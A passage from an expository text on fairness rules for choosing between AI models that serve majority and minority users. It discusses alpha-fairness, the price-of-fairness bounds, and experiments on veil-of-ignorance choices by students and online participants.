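| 100 | 0.307 | 0.614 | 0.620 | R |

The formula selects P when $\alpha$ is below about 1.6, Q when it is between about 1.6 and 71, and R only when it is higher. At 71, a slight gain to a minority user under Q counts over 700 million times as much as the same gain to a majority user. This relative weight is much larger than the fixed weight of 81 that made Q and R equal because it shrinks towards 1 as the two groups' satisfaction converges. The formula therefore covers a wide range of moral opinions, and R is the best choice under almost none of them.

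The formula needs a satisfaction scale with a meaningful zero, which reward models don't provide. If we add 1 to every number in the example, the choice at $\alpha = 2$ changes from Q back to P. Adding the same amount to every group's satisfaction never changes which model has the highest average or the highest minimum, though. A developer who wants an intermediate rule therefore has to decide what zero satisfaction means before choosing $\alpha$.

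Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have already trained a small language model on a version of this formula. In *GTAlign*, they rewarded the model for the geometric mean of two scores, which is the case $\alpha = 1$ with equal weights. They chose it over a simple sum because the reward falls to zero if either score does, and because raising the lower score helps more. In their user study, satisfaction rose by 11.3%. One score was for the user and the other was for the model itself, which lost points for long answers, for example. The experiment therefore shows that the formula works as a training reward, but not how it affects different groups of users.

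### How much the worst-off rule can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measured the cost of a fair rule as the share of the highest possible total that the rule gives up. For $n$ parties, they proved that the worst-off rule costs at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

They also bounded the cost of proportional fairness, which is the formula above at $\alpha = 1$ with every party weighted equally.

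| Parties | Worst-off rule costs at most | Proportional fairness costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 18% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

A case with three parties shows how the loss arises. Suppose A, B and C could each reach a satisfaction of 1 if the developer served only them. A and B compete for nearly all of the model's capacity and C needs very little, so $u_A + u_B + 0.01\,u_C$ cannot exceed 1. The highest total is 1.99, with C at 1 and A and B at 0.495 each. The worst-off rule gives all three 0.4975, for a total of 1.49, which is 25% less. C loses about half of its satisfaction so that A and B can each gain 0.0025.

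These are worst cases. The loss reaches the bound only if some parties need very little capacity, the rest compete with one another, and serving the first group still takes a little from the others. If C needed no capacity, Rawls's tie-breaking version would leave it at 1 and nothing would be lost. The bound rises with the number of parties because the rule can then hold back more of those that need little capacity. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) confirms that the 2011 bound for the worst-off rule cannot be lowered when its conditions hold. In the original image and text experiments, Group DRO lowered measured average accuracy by far less, one to four points.

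The proof requires that each party can reach the same maximum and that any mixture of two possible results is also possible. The P, Q, R example meets neither condition, because the majority can reach 0.90 but the minority only 0.62, and the only options are the three models, not mixtures of them. R's average is 26% below P's, well over the table's 11% bound for two parties. Most of the excess arises because the majority has nine times as many people, while the theorem gives each party equal weight. Even with the two groups weighted equally, R's total is 11.4% below the best total, slightly over the bound. If each of the 100 users is a separate party, the bound is 96%, which hardly limits the loss.

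### What students chose for a society

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi. They and their colleagues ran 98 experiments with groups of students, usually five to a group, in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, participants learned four principles for distributing income, passed a test on them, and practiced by choosing distributions and then drawing an income class from a bag. They earned $1 for every $10,000 of the income they drew. The group then had to agree unanimously, by secret ballot, on one principle that would govern a final, larger payment, again without knowing who would draw which class.

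One practice problem offered four distributions with five income classes. The averages below assume that the classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | highest average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
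| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | highest minimum |

Moving from distribution 1 to 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by $400. Moving from 3 to 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by $3,000. As with P, Q and R, most of the gain for the worst-off reduces the average only slightly, and the last part reduces it much more.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and only one chose the highest minimum. In discussion, students wanted to make sure nobody went without food or shelter, but worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but this doesn't commit them to making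 their worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

The students' individual rankings count against the idea that groups settled on a floor as a compromise because they had to agree unanimously. In groups that chose a floor, members gave that principle an average score of 24.7 before the discussion began, compared with 16.3 for maximizing the average and 7.9 for maximizing the minimum. The students' backgrounds also didn't predict what their groups chose. The floor won in all 14 North American groups under the basic conditions and in 9 of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement.

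The students agreed much less about where to put the floor. The average floor was between $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, close to the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, and $19,700 in Warsaw. In the practice problem, a group that voted for a floor of $11,000 would have ended up with the same result as a group that voted for the average, since even distribution 1 pays everyone at least $12,000. The students also had only a few dollars at stake, while Rawls was writing about people's whole lives.

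### What people chose for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about AI. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analyzed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and chose one of two rules for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the densest fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and the rest did not.

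In the first four studies, participants who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off than those who knew it. Their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high in the first, small study, 2.6 times in the second, and 2.2 times in the third, where people played the game in real time. The odds were still 4.5 times as high in the fourth study, even though participants knew that the other players were computer programs. If 40% of the participants who knew their field chose the rule, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 63% of the others chose it.

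The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. They focused mainly on people who would now lose by repeating their choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their field kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Of the people who had chosen the largest harvest, about 30% kept their choice, whether or not they had known their field.

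Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness drives these choices more than fear of a bad result. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5% and their politics for 2.5% or less. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

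Two features of the design limit what a developer can conclude. First, participants saw only two rules, and neither was a floor, which was the favorite in the earlier experiments. Someone who wanted a floor would probably have picked the rule that helped the disadvantaged, since it was closer. Second, the original description mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged", which may have prompted some of the concern for fairness. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the results only as bar charts, and the veil no longer had a detectable effect on people's choices.

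Other experiments support parts of both results. Weidinger and colleagues report that people in laboratory studies of the veil generally give more priority to the worst-off. In one of these studies, the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) found that people gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, so dislike of risk cannot fully explain that priority. But Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, found that the veil can push people towards Harsanyi's answer. In one case, they asked participants whether to take a patient off oxygen to save nine others. Participants who first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten were more willing to save the nine.

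The difference may lie in what people were told about their chances and in what was at stake for each person. Huang and colleagues' participants compared one death with nine, and each death was equally bad, so there was no worse-off group to protect by accepting a worse total. In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) varied the share of people who gained or lost from a distribution and the size of the gains and losses. He found that judgments of fairness show several of the same biases as decisions about risk. A developer who asked users to choose among P, Q and R might therefore get different answers depending on whether Q was described as a gain for the minority or a loss for the majority.
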